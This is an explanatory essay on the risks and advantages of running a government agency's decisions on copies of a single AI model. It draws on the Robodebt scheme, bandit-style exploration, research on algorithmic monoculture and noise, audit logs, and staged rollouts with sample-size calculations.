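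A limited online release began in July 2016, and its last stage involved about 1,000 people. In September the department moved to 20,000 notices a week without properly evaluating the pilot or the manual version. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 such files in a year. They picked the cases most likely to involve an overpayment, checked the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Under the new scheme most people were meant to deal only with a website, and the department deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off its letters.

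So Robodebt started small, but this protected hardly anyone because nobody used the early results to decide whether to continue. The government also had a strong reason not to wait, since it expected the package of measures that included the scheme to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly by recovering these debts. In terms of the earlier calculation, officials believed that each week of delay was very costly. They were wrong because they had overestimated the number and average size of the debts. An agency that overestimates the benefits of its own rule will nearly always conclude that a trial would delay them too long.

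One wrong debt notice was hard to tell from a correct one. The notices did not explain the calculation, and to prove they owed nothing, people had to find payslips from as long as five years earlier, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. But so many notices went out that the error became public. By December 2016 and January 2017, newspapers and social media were full of accounts of demonstrably wrong debts, and the national body for community services had written to the minister to explain what was wrong with averaging. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people had debts based on averaging.

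The alarm therefore came about four months after the full launch. The government did not stop using averaging as the sole basis for debts until 19 November 2019, about 34 months after the alarm. It eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The 381,000 and the 99,404 count slightly different groups, but comparing them suggests that most of the people affected received their debts after the alarm.

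In those 34 months the government received one warning after another:

- The department paused the system in January 2017 to fix practical problems. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government, reported in April that the system followed the law, and it started up again. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.
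- Members of an appeals tribunal cancelled a number of debts on the ground that averaging alone could not prove that anyone owed money. The department followed their directions in those cases and carried on averaging for everybody else. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, so other people with the same kind of debt could not easily learn of them.
- In August 2018 an outside law firm wrote in a draft that the method was not permissible. Nobody had the draft completed, and nobody acted on it.

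The government changed course only after two people took their cases to the Federal Court and the government's top legal adviser told it that averaged income alone could not establish a debt.

Some of this evidence counts against the view that losing natural variation is the main danger of handing decisions to a single system. The department already had a comparison from 2014, a pilot from 2015 and tribunal members who had reached a different answer in individual cases. More variation would have given it more evidence of the same kind, which it would probably also have ignored. But staying at 1,000 people while the lawyers argued would still have limited the harm, because very few of the 381,000 would have received a bill.

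The staff who used to check each file had also limited the number of cases, because they could check only so many. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* quotes the inquiry's conclusion that automation and the removal of human intervention were "a key factor in the harm it did". The remaining staff had trouble with the new system too, but their managers had told them to direct people to the website. Among its 57 recommendations, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) urged the agency to give frontline staff better ways to report problems and to make managers review and answer these reports. It also asked the government to consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions.

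## Whether a shared model stops discovering better options

Frontline staff can often tell an agency that a procedure is hurting people. They have more trouble noticing that a tolerable procedure is worse than one nobody uses, because nothing goes wrong. In the housing example, one official telephoned claimants only because she disliked writing letters. If every copy of a model sends letters instead, and letters settle half of the mismatches, few claimants will think to complain that nobody rang them. The ministry will learn how well calls work only if someone sometimes tries a method that doesn't look best at the time.

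### Letters or telephone calls

Computer scientists study this choice through the multi-armed bandit problem, named after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates, and each time sees only the result of the machine she plays. She exploits when she plays the machine that has paid best so far, and explores when she tries one she knows less about. A player who never explores on purpose is called greedy.

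Suppose letters settle 50% of mismatches and calls settle 60%, but the ministry knows neither figure and tries each method on five claimants. Three of the letters work, but only one of the calls does. Calls would do this badly or worse about 9% of the time. A greedy ministry now sends letters. As it sends more, their measured success rate approaches 50%, while the rate for calls stays at 20% because nobody makes any. The ministry would return to calls only if the average for letters fell below 20%, and the chance of that ever happening is less than 1 in 1,000.

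If the ministry handles 10,000 mismatches a week, it will leave about 1,000 more unsettled each week than it would by calling. Researchers call this kind of loss "regret", the gap between what the best option would have achieved and what people's actual choices achieved.

A larger first trial would probably have prevented the mistake. With five tries of each method, calls do worse than letters 26% of the time. With 100 tries of each, this falls to about 7%, and with 1,000 to about 3 in a million. So the danger is greatest for methods that an agency has hardly tried, and for kinds of case that come up only a few times a year.

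A decision-maker can also avoid the trap by giving extra credit to options with short records. The upper confidence bound method, or UCB, does this. A common version gives each option a score:

score = success rate + √(2 ln t ÷ n)

Here t is the total number of tries so far, and n is the number of tries of this option. After 20 letters, ten of which worked, and the five calls, letters score 0.50 + 0.57 = 1.07 and calls score 0.20 + 1.13 = 1.33. The ministry therefore makes another call, and keeps returning to calls until it has enough results to judge them.

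A single model that followed such a method could explore plenty. But Hedden and Raghavan doubt that its users would accept this, because the person who gets the uncertain option today takes a risk for the benefit of later users. Hardly anyone would buy a car that is probably second best so that future buyers can learn from it. So they ask what happens when everybody is greedy, meaning that each person chooses the option that currently looks best.

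### One record or several

In the model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two options, each of which succeeds or fails at a fixed but unknown rate. Everyone first sees the same small sample of results for both options. Under monoculture, each person also sees the choices and results of everyone who came before. Under polyculture, people belong to k separate groups and see earlier choices and results only from their own group. Everyone picks the option with the higher success rate in the results they can see.

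Hedden and Raghavan count it as a failure if an observer who could read every group's records at the end would not identify the better option. They simulated 1,000 rounds, drawing the two success rates from a Beta(2,2) distribution, which makes rates near 50% more likely than very high or very low ones. Monoculture failed more often than polyculture whatever the size of the shared starting sample, and more groups meant fewer failures.

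Their Theorem 1 states that this holds for any two different success rates (short of 0% and 100%), provided that the process runs for long enough. The proof uses the fact that a greedy group eventually stops switching. If it kept trying both options forever, its averages would approach the true rates and it would drop the worse option. So every group settles on one option for good, and there is some chance p that it settles on the worse one. In the long run:

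chance of failure with one shared record = p

chance of failure with k separate groups ≤ p^k

The separate groups fail only if all of them settle on the worse option. If some groups settle on each option, the observer keeps getting data on both and can tell which is better.

A simplified case shows the rough size of the effect. Suppose everyone knows that letters settle half of all mismatches, but nobody knows that calls settle 60%. The first two calls both worked, and every office heard about them. A greedy group keeps calling as long as at least half of the calls on its record have worked. The chance that its success rate ever drops below half, and it stops calling, is (0.4 ÷ 0.6)³, or about 30%. If all 1,000 offices share one record, there is about a 30% chance that they all stop calling. If they form five groups with separate records, the chance that all five stop is about 0.2%.

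But each of the five groups still has a 30% chance of giving up, so on average the same share of claimants ends up with the worse method under both arrangements. The only advantage of separate groups is that someone could compare their records and see that calls work better. Claimants benefit only if that person then persuades the groups that gave up to start calling again.

Separate groups don't protect against bad luck they all share. If everyone had heard that only one of the first five calls worked, all five groups would have started with letters and stayed with them. Something similar could happen if a vendor tested calls briefly before releasing its model, got poor results, and told every agency.

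The theorem depends above all on everyone being greedy. The official who rang claimants because she disliked writing letters was not greedy, and officials like her explore even when letters have the better record. Real offices may therefore discover more than the theorem's separate groups do. The model also favours monoculture by assuming that each result goes into the record and affects the next choice. Copies of a language model don't usually learn from their cases this way unless someone collects the results and changes their instructions or retrains them.

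### Scientists who share their results

Philosophers of science reached a similar conclusion earlier by asking how much scientists should know about each other's experiments. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) imagines four medical researchers who must choose between an old treatment they understand well and a new one that is actually better. Their individual estimates of the chance that the new treatment is better are 33%, 49%, 51% and 66%, so only the last two try it. Each gets a mildly discouraging result, which has a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse.

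When the four share these results, even the most optimistic lowers her estimate from 66% to 46%. Nobody tries the new treatment again, and since further work on the old one provides no information about the new one, nobody finds out that they were wrong. The chance that both results would be discouraging was 16% (0.4²). If the optimist had seen only her own result, her estimate would still have been about 56%, and she would have run another experiment.

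Zollman then simulated groups of up to about ten researchers, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. Researchers in a ring, who each heard only from their two neighbours, found the better option more often than researchers who all heard from each other. But when fully connected groups did find it, they found it much faster. When only one researcher in a group of six still used the better option, a fully connected group was almost three times as likely as the most reliable network to have nobody using it in the next round.

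This result holds only when the problem is hard. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, reran the simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had compared success rates of 50% and 50.1%. When the gap was larger, the groups were bigger, or each researcher collected more data per round, keeping researchers apart no longer helped and only slowed them down. A ministry that gets thousands of results a week and wants to detect a difference of 10 points has an easy problem by these standards. It would probably do better to share everything, provided that it tries both methods.

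More data reduces the effect of bad luck, but not of a flaw in how everyone collects it. Zollman (2009) illustrates the need for diversity with research on stomach ulcers. In 1954 the American doctor Eddy Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria, using a stain that was poor at revealing the bacterium responsible. Most researchers then lost interest in the idea that bacteria cause ulcers, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s, work that later won them a Nobel Prize. Similarly, if every copy of a model records "no answer" when a claimant rings back the next day, the ministry's figure would still be misleading after a million calls.

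Human offices may be less separate than the theorem requires, because they copy each other. *Beliefs and Social Networks* (Zollman, 2025) uses a bag of red and blue marbles to show how this can mislead a group even when everyone reasons correctly. People take turns to draw three marbles in private, then announce which colour they think is more common. Suppose you draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you all said "red". The first must have drawn at least two red marbles, which cancels out your draw. The second probably adds a little more evidence for red, and the third would have said "red" whatever they drew. So you say "red" too, and the people after you never learn that you drew mostly blue.

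In laboratory versions of this game, groups failed to use all the information they had, much as the theory predicts. But some participants trusted their own draw over what they had heard, which gave the people after them new information. If benefits offices hear which method other offices use but not how well it works, 1,000 of them could follow the first few. A shared model with a good record of results might then discover more than they do.

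### Hiring from one list

A shared algorithm can also make decisions worse when nobody is trying to learn anything. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that take turns, in random order, to hire the best remaining candidate on their list. If both use the same algorithm, the second firm gets the runner-up from a list with the same mistakes, whereas its own recruiter would have assessed the candidates independently. Under certain assumptions, the algorithm can be accurate enough that each firm gains by using it whatever the other does, but not accurate enough to make up for the lost independent assessment, so both firms would be better off if neither used it. The loss was about 4% in one example, and some ways of modelling the errors produce no loss. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) examines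 how large the loss can get and concludes that monoculture in such markets does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare.

Competition for candidates also counteracts the failure to explore in hiring. Only one firm can hire the top candidate, so the others have to hire less promising people and find out how they perform. Hedden and Raghavan used a simulation of 100 candidates over 200 rounds to test whether this is enough. In each round, the firms take turns hiring the best remaining candidate by their own estimates, and then every firm sees how all the hires performed. Under monoculture, all firms start with the same five past results for each candidate, while under polyculture each firm starts with its own five results for each candidate.

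For every number of firms tested, polyculture had lower total regret than monoculture, and an observer with all the records would have misjudged fewer candidates. But part of this advantage may come from more data. With 20 firms, for instance, polyculture starts with 100 results for each candidate, while monoculture starts with five.

Hedden and Raghavan therefore added another version of monoculture, in which all firms share one record that pools everything the polyculture firms knew at the start. This version had much lower regret than polyculture, and an observer would have misjudged about as many candidates in each. So when the two systems had the same information, sharing it was better. But Hedden and Raghavan doubt that anyone could in practice pool what hiring managers know, since asking every manager's opinion might defeat the purpose of building an algorithm.

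### From hiring to public decisions

Hedden and Raghavan give several reasons for worrying less about monoculture, one of which is that places are scarce. They leave medicine and criminal justice, which are structured differently from hiring, to later research. Their reasons don't all apply equally well to a government office.

Scarcity can force identical agents to try other options when a service fills up. If every copy refers tenants to the same debt adviser, that adviser will soon be full, and the ministry will find out how good the other advisers are. An overcrowded jail might likewise force a court to release people whom its model would have detained, and the court would then see how they behave. Scarcity doesn't help with the choice between letters and calls, because sending a letter to one claimant doesn't stop an office from sending one to the next, so 1,000 offices can keep sending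 letters indefinitely.

Hedden and Raghavan also point out that varied users can supply exploration without any extra sacrifice. Some people have unusual tastes, some like taking risks, and some ignore an algorithm's recommendations. A diner can try a restaurant at the bottom of the list, but a claimant usually can't choose how an office handles the case. Claimants do differ in other ways, and the model may ring those with no fixed address while it writes to everyone else. The ministry would then learn how well calls work for that group, who may not be much like other tenants. Some claimants will also ring the office themselves if the letter gives a number, but they may be better organised than the rest, and their cases might have been easy to settle anyway.

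Officials who are free to overrule the model can explore in the way Hedden and Raghavan describe. Research they cite suggests that even a small amount of this variety can be enough. The ministry would have to record why an official overruled the model, because an official who rings only the claimants she expects to be helpful will make calls look better than they are.

The operator of a single model can also explore on purpose. Google, Netflix and LinkedIn already do this by showing people some results that their algorithms rate lower. A ministry has good reason to do the same, because it can use what it learns on next year's claims. Suppose that each week it calls 100 of its 10,000 claimants instead of sending them letters. If calls settle 10 percentage points fewer mismatches than letters, the trial leaves about ten more unsettled each week. If calls settle 10 points more, switching everyone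 to calls settles about 1,000 more each week.

The case for exploring is much weaker when the uncertain option is to release a defendant who may be violent, or to stop a family's income. Benefit claimants also can't switch to another government to avoid an experiment, the way users can leave a website. A ministry also gets its results more slowly. Netflix can see within minutes whether someone likes a film, while rent arrears may take a year to appear.

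Deliberate exploration also works only with options already on the list. The official who picked up the telephone added an option that nobody at the ministry had considered, and the bandit model has no way to add options. A ministry could ask the AI model for ideas. Copies of a model gave much more varied answers when Ballestero and colleagues told them to list 100 possibilities and pick one at random, though listing colours or cities is easier than listing workable office procedures.

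Pooled information is probably the reason that applies best to a ministry. Rival firms are reluctant to share what they know about candidates, but a ministry already owns the records of all its offices. Before switching to a single model, it could compare how mismatches turned out in offices that phoned people and in offices that wrote to them. It could then give the copies better instructions than any one office had. The ministry would need to know which method officials used. Many won't have bothered to record a two-minute call, but the ministry can ask them while they still work there.

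## What a single model makes easier to see and correct

A claimant whose official prefers to telephone gets a quick answer, while someone with the same problem in the next town waits for a letter. A ministry may learn something from that difference, but how each claimant is treated depends on luck, and in some agencies the consequences can be much worse than a delay.

### Decisions that depend on who makes them

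In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag analysed 133,000 decisions by 884 US asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In Miami's immigration court, one judge granted asylum to 5% of Colombian applicants and another granted it to 88%. Half of the judges there approved Colombians at more than one and a half times the court's average rate or less than half of it. In one regional office, some officers approved no Chinese applicants, while others approved as many as 68%.

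Differences between the cases are unlikely to explain gaps this large. According to TRAC's *Asylum Disparities Persist, Regardless of Court Location and Nationality*, each court assigns its cases at random, so its judges should have similar rates. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues found that an applicant's chances depended strongly on the judge's gender and earlier career, and on the quality of the applicant's lawyer. Using copies of one model would remove the influence of the judge's gender and career. The lawyer's quality would probably still matter, because a good lawyer also gives a model a better file to read.

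Some judges differ in the rules they apply, not just in how strict they are. In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), researchers fitted sets of simple decision trees to each judge's decisions, then tested them on other judges' decisions. The trees that described Judge 16 did not fit Judges 1 and 8, though some other pairs of judges were more alike.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein call unwanted differences of this kind noise. Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise*, mention a study of judges in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years. The authors also measured noise at an insurance company, where several underwriters priced the same policies. To compare two underwriters, they divided the difference between the two prices by the average. Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem*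 gives the example of quotes of $9,500 and $16,700:

(16,700 − 9,500) ÷ 13,100 ≈ 55%

That was also the median difference between underwriters, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your company?* (2021). Among claims adjusters, it was 43%. When 828 executives in various industries were asked how much variation they expected, their median answer was 10%.

Fixed rules can reduce noise without any AI. As strategy+business recounts, a 1984 US law led to mandatory sentencing ranges, and differences between judges fell significantly. In 2005 the Supreme Court made the ranges advisory, and the disparity doubled.

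### Noise and shared error

Sibony and Sunstein distinguish noise from bias, an error that most people make in the same direction, and point out that both contribute to total error in the same way. Statisticians usually express this with squared errors:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose the correct allowance is €500, and two officials handle equal numbers of cases. One pays €440 and the other pays €560. Their average is correct, so bias is 0 and noise is 60. If a model sets every payment at €440, bias is −60 and noise is 0. The average squared error is 3,600 in both cases. However, every claimant is €60 short under the model, while the officials underpay half of the claimants and overpay the rest.

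An agency can measure noise without knowing the correct answer. In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, Sibony describes a noise audit, in which an organisation gives many people the same case and compares their answers. When an investment firm did this, any two analysts differed by 44% on average. The two housing officials would differ by 24% (120 ÷ 500). The copies would not differ at all, so they would pass the audit while underpaying everyone. Somebody has to work out that the correct amount is €500 to find their error.

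Once somebody finds an error in a single model, one change corrects every later payment. With 1,000 officials, the ministry would have to find out who pays too little and who pays too much, and persuade each of them to change. The best argument for a single model is that its errors, though they affect more people, may be much easier to correct.

### A risk score in child protection

An AI tool might also make officials' decisions more alike even when officials have the final say. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where small teams decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. From December 2021, team leaders could see a score from 1 to 20 predicting a child's risk of being removed from home within two years. For technical reasons, the score was available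 only in morning meetings, so afternoon cases could serve as a comparison group.

The researchers report modest effects that faded over time. Teams with access to the score investigated fewer low-risk reports but did not investigate more high-risk ones. They also used a less intrusive kind of assessment for more of the cases they took up. In the low-risk band, teams that used the score were about 9 to 14 percentage points less likely to investigate, depending on what the researchers adjusted for. The reduction was only about 4 or 5 points when the researchers compared cases by whether the score was available, regardless of whether anyone used it.

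The study's design is weaker than the abstract suggests. The abstract describes a difference-in-differences comparison, but according to the paper's discussion of limitations, this was impossible because unreliable timestamps kept the researchers from separating morning and afternoon meetings before the score was introduced. Afterwards, morning teams took up 48% of reports and afternoon teams 37%, but nobody can tell how much of that gap already existed. The results on repeat reports also conflict. In one comparison, use of the score is associated with a share of children reported again within two years that is about 3 percentage points lower. In another, the share reported again is higher where teams used the score, at 56% against 51%.

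Haim and Vaithianathan write that the tool seems to allow "less noisy decisions", but they do not report how much supervisors' decisions differed from each other with and without the score. Their study is therefore poor evidence that the tool made supervisors' decisions more alike.

A randomised trial gives better evidence that such a tool can help. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) studied 4,681 cases in which chance decided whether a team could consult an algorithm about a family. Access to the algorithm improved children's wellbeing and halved differences in harm by race, ethnicity, gender and socioeconomic status. People still made every decision, so the trial supports giving officials advice from a single model but did not test letting the model decide.

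### One faulty instruction, step by step

When copies of a model make the decisions, a ministry can investigate and correct them in ways it can't with human officials. Suppose the ministry's instruction again leads the copies to stop allowances because of a €2 difference. In the first four weeks, the 1,000 offices handle 400,000 cases and stop 40,000 allowances.

Each copy can save the same information about every case: the two income figures, the documents, the instruction, the model version and the decision. Human officials often record much less, and each office may keep its records differently.

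In the fourth week, a tenant complains that she lost her allowance over a €2 mismatch. An analyst sorts the 40,000 stopped allowances by the size of the mismatch and finds the same afternoon that about 3,100 involved less than €10. With human officials, the analyst might have had to write to 1,000 offices and rely on whatever notes they had kept.

The ministry drafts a new instruction to ignore differences under €10. Before anyone uses it, staff can run the 400,000 saved files through the model again. They should also rerun the files with the old instruction, to find out how many decisions change by chance. The results might look like this:

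| Change from the original decision | Old instruction again | New instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped before, paid now | 200 | 3,300 |
| Paid before, stopped now | 200 | 500 |

The new instruction would restore the allowance to about 3,100 people, beyond the 200 whose result changes by chance. But it would also take it from about 300 people who would otherwise keep it. Perhaps the copies now treat €10 as a strict limit and no longer accept a payslip that explains a larger difference. Staff can read those 300 or so files and fix the instruction's wording before anyone loses their allowance.

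Then the ministry sends the corrected instruction to every copy and uses the log to find the tenants it has to repay. The fault was causing about 775 tenants a week to lose their allowance, so correcting it in a day rather than eight weeks spares about 6,000 people. Officials may take much longer to change. In the county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, the score's effect faded even though teams seemed to consult it more often over time.

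A bad correction can spread just as fast, as Cloudflare's engineers found in December 2025 when they switched off a testing tool. The rerun makes this less likely because it can reveal side effects such as the 300 new refusals.

### What a rerun leaves out

Rerunning old cases shows which decisions would change, but not what would have happened to people as a result. Suppose 620 of the 3,100 tenants with small mismatches are now in rent arrears. Some would have fallen behind anyway, but the ministry can't tell how many because hardly any similar tenants kept their allowance.

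A rerun is even less informative if the new instruction changes what an agent does before it decides. Suppose the instruction tells the copies to call tenants first. The saved files don't contain what the tenants would have said, so staff would have to make up the answers or try the instruction on new cases. Staff might learn that the copies now place a call in 3,100 old cases, but not how many of those calls would have resolved the case.

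### Tracing discrimination to its source

Hedden and Raghavan suggest that monoculture might make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because hiring results depend directly on one algorithm's ranking. With several algorithms, results also depend on how the rankings interact and which firm hires first. In an example they use for a related point, Firm 1 ranks three candidates A, B, C, Firm 2 ranks them A, C, B, and each firm hires its highest-ranked candidate still available. If Firm 1 goes first, it hires A, Firm 2 hires C, and B is left without a job. If Firm 2 goes first, C is left without one. To explain why B is unemployed, an investigator needs both rankings and the hiring order. With one shared ranking, the bottom candidate misses out whichever firm goes first.

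This argument applies less directly to benefits offices, which don't compete for claimants. Each refusal already comes from one office. But discrimination may arise from the separate habits of 1,000 offices, and the people harmed may struggle to prove that their cases share a cause.

Two American lawsuits illustrate this. In *Wal-Mart Stores, Inc. v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million current and former female employees wanted to sue together over pay and promotion decisions that local supervisors had made at their own discretion. The US Supreme Court did not allow it, holding that leaving these decisions to supervisors was "just the opposite of a uniform employment practice", as Bloomberg Law's *Wal-Mart Stores v. Dukes* explains.

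The second case concerns Workday, whose software helps employers process job applications. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through it without success, and alleges that its AI disadvantages applicants over 40. The *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, allowed him to notify other applicants who might join the case. The judge reasoned that Mobley had sufficiently alleged a "unified policy", the use of one AI system to score, sort, rank or screen people. She also reasoned that the same evidence could show whether this policy harmed older applicants as a group.

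The two courts applied different procedures, and the standard at this stage of the Workday case is lenient. Workday denies that it recommends applicants, says employers can switch off its AI features, and may later ask the court to make the applicants proceed separately. The law firm Duane Morris notes that a further decision in June 2026 was not a final ruling on the merits either, so the case is not evidence that the software discriminates. It does suggest that people can more easily join together to challenge a single system than to challenge thousands of supervisors.

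### What a search of the log can miss

Some of these advantages come from keeping central records, whether people or a model make the decisions. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues could compare human judges because the government had databases of their decisions. A model makes it easier to record the evidence behind each decision and lets staff run the same case again, but a well-run human agency can also search its cases.

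Even a complete log of decisions may lack facts an investigator needs. The child protection system stored a risk score for every report, even when no team could see it, but it had no race on record for 44% of the children because the people who reported them supplied that information and did not always know it. If a housing log leaves out rent arrears, an analyst can count the allowances the copies stopped but not the tenants who fell behind on their rent.

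Someone independent also needs access to the log. Mobley's lawyers depend largely on what Workday must disclose during the lawsuit. With Robodebt, the government held much of the evidence of error and continued the scheme. If only the ministry that wrote the instruction can search the log, it may not want to look for mistakes when repaying people would be expensive.

The result can also depend on which test an investigator chooses. A common test for police discrimination compares how often officers' decisions about different groups prove justified, such as how often a search finds something illegal. If searches of one group succeed less often, officers may be searching that group on weaker grounds. In *A simple, statistically robust test of discrimination*, Gaebler and Goel (2025) applied this kind of test to California police stops, and the results indicated discrimination against White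 people in a third of the state's large police agencies. With their own test, which requires group differences in both how often officers act and how often the action proves justified, they found consistent evidence of discrimination against racial minorities in the same data.

In the housing example, suppose hourly workers are more likely than salaried workers to have a €2 mismatch. An investigator who compares only claimants with equal mismatches will find that the copies treat both groups alike. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring disparate impact in human and machine decisions*, propose a measure of "unjustified" disparities that would count different outcomes for people with similar qualifications as discrimination, whether or not anyone intended them. An investigator using this measure would compare hourly and salaried workers who were equally entitled to the allowance,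 and would probably see the problem. But she would first have to establish who was entitled, and she couldn't do that from the log alone because it contains only the copies' decisions.

### Officials who object

A local official may notice the problem without any of this analysis. When she reads that she must stop a family's allowance over €2, she may call the ministry to object or refuse to do it. Her refusal protects the claimants whose cases she handles, and her call may reveal a type of error nobody had thought to look for.

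A few such people are enough to raise the alarm. If each of 1,000 officials independently had a 1 in 200 chance of objecting, the chance of at least one objection would be over 99% (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰). Real officials share training and fear the same managers, so the true figure would be lower, and an objection helps only if someone acts on it. A ministry can also tell copies of a model to flag instructions that seem harmful, and count the flags centrally within minutes. But if the model hardly ever flags a €2 stoppage, adding more copies won't help much.

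Officials who work alongside a model can still give this kind of warning, especially when they have information the model doesn't use. The child protection score excluded the newest report by design, so a team could read about a new injury that had no effect on the score. Haim and Vaithianathan suggest that agencies could investigate every high-risk case unless the team gives a written reason for overriding the score. The agency would then have a searchable record of objections.

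The county had no such rule, and the researchers can't say why the score lost its influence. Staff may have learned from it or come to disregard it. If they had a good reason to disregard it, that reason isn't in the county's data.

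## Staged starts, holdout groups and random assignment

A ministry that runs its offices on copies of one model has to set up its own comparisons. It can introduce the copies in a few offices at a time, or keep some claimants on the old procedure. It can also change a copy's instructions from one case to the next, because a model doesn't need retraining to follow a different rule.

### How a staged rollout works

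Starting in 100 offices instead of 1,000 greatly reduces the harm from a faulty rule, but only if someone is ready to stop the rollout. Robodebt, for example, started small and grew anyway. Cloudflare already had a stricter routine for new software before its outages in 2025. Its own staff use the new version first, followed by a growing percentage of customers. Cloudflare says each team must decide beforehand which measurements indicate success or failure, how the release will proceed, and what happens if it goes wrong. Some teams wait longer between stages, and some set such tight error limits that they expect false alarms. If a stage fails, the system automatically restores the old version.

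In 2026 Cloudflare announced that it had finished extending this routine to settings, as it had promised after the outages. A new tool called Snapstone packages a change, releases it in stages, and undoes it if the servers' health deteriorates. Most of the company's own changes no longer reach the whole network at once.

A housing ministry could use the same steps:

1. The copies start in 10 of the 1,000 offices, which together decide 1,000 cases a week.
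2. Before they start, the ministry chooses what to measure, such as wrong decisions, complaints and rent arrears.
3. It sets the waiting time to suit the slowest measure it wants to rely on. Auditors can recheck a week's decisions within a fortnight, but arrears may take months to appear.
4. It sets a stopping rule. If auditors find 30 or more wrong decisions among 1,000, all the copies go back to the previous procedure.
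5. If they find fewer, the ministry widens the rollout to 50 offices, then 250, then all of them, and auditors recheck another 1,000 cases before each step.

Suppose officials used to get 2% of cases wrong, and the rollout stops if a check of 1,000 cases finds 30 or more errors. If the copies do as well as the officials did, each check has about a 2% chance of stopping them by mistake, and over three checks the chance is about 6%. If the copies get 4% wrong, a single check stops them more than 95% of the time. If they get 3% wrong, it stops them only about half the time, even though at 100,000 cases a week the extra percentage point means 1,000 more wrong decisions every week.

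The ministry also needs to decide what the copies should do when something breaks. Cloudflare's systems now keep using the last settings that worked, which the company calls "fail stale". If those are unavailable, each system either lets traffic through or blocks it, as engineers have decided in advance. For a housing agent that can't read a tax record, the equivalent of letting traffic through would be to keep paying the allowance until a person has looked at the file.

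Stopping a change doesn't repair what it has already done. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a faulty change that disconnected blocks of customers' internet addresses. Because the change reached customers gradually, engineers could stop it after about 50 minutes, when it had disconnected 1,100 blocks, a quarter of those at risk. The incident lasted more than six hours, mostly because engineers had to restore the old settings. They restored about 300 blocks by hand because a software bug had deleted the settings those blocks needed. A ministry that stops its copies of an AI agent after a week may likewise spend months finding and repaying the affected tenants.

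### Who goes first

Cloudflare now releases changes to one of its main systems to customers on the free plan first. This is a sensible way to limit damage, since a crash on a free customer's website does less harm than a crash at a bank. It also gives good warning of visible failures, because software that crashes on free customers' sites will probably crash on others too.

Free customers are a poor comparison group for paying ones, who may have busier websites and use more features. A ministry has the same problem if it starts with offices that volunteer. Suppose the volunteers used to get 1% of cases wrong and the other offices 2%, and the model then gets 2% wrong in the volunteers' offices. A manager who compares the two groups sees 2% in both and concludes that the model does no harm, although it has doubled the error rate wherever it is in use. The manager could instead compare how much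 each group's error rate changed, but the volunteers may already have been improving faster than the others.

If the ministry draws the starting offices by lot, the two groups differ only by chance, and it can calculate how large such differences are likely to be. It has to put the offices in some order anyway, so a lottery adds little burden. The main drawback is that some badly prepared offices will start early. The ministry could therefore begin with a few willing offices to catch crashes and obvious mistakes, then draw lots for the rest.

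### How many cases a comparison takes

With random assignment, the ministry can work out how many cases it needs to tell an error rate of 2% from one of 3%. It first has to choose how often it is prepared to be wrong. Researchers commonly accept a 5% chance of announcing a difference when there is none (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists (the power). For two error rates p₁ and p₂, the standard approximation is

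cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% and the 0.84 from the 80%. With 2% and 3%:

7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0291) ÷ 0.0001 ≈ 3,800

The ministry therefore needs about 7,600 cases in all, less than a tenth of what its offices decide in a week. Checking them is the hard part, because someone has to establish the right answer in each one. Smaller differences take many more cases to detect, and auditors would have to check about 13,800 per group to tell 2% from 2.5%.

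These figures assume that each case is a separate piece of evidence. If the ministry assigns whole offices to the old or the new rule, that isn't true, because claimants at one office share a local rental market and the same staff. Statisticians measure this with the intra-office correlation, the share of all variation between cases that comes from differences between offices. With m cases per office and a correlation of ρ, the required number of cases is larger by a factor of

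1 + (m − 1) × ρ

For offices with 100 cases each and a correlation of 0.02, the factor is 1 + 99 × 0.02 = 2.98. The ministry then needs about 11,400 cases per group, or 114 offices. Checking more cases at each office helps little. With 1,000 cases per office, the ministry would still need about 80 offices per group, and auditors would have to check seven times as many cases.

Human officials usually have to be assigned by office or by person, because an official can hardly follow a strict rule for one claimant and forget it for the next. A copy of a model can switch rules between cases, so the ministry can have a computer choose at random whether the copy gets the old or new instruction for each case. Every office then has cases of both kinds, local conditions affect both groups equally, and about 3,800 cases per group are enough.

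### When one case affects another

This saving depends on the cases not affecting one another. If the new instruction sends tenants to a debt adviser, the adviser may have no time left for tenants under the old one. The old instruction will then look worse than it is. To avoid this, the ministry would have to assign whole towns to one instruction or the other, which requires more cases.

People who work with a model can also connect cases, because they carry what they learn from one case into the next. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, study tools that advise a person who makes the final decision. Users may come to trust such a tool too much, grow tired of its alerts, or learn when it is reliable. Only 51 of the 274 randomised trials in their review dealt with such changes.

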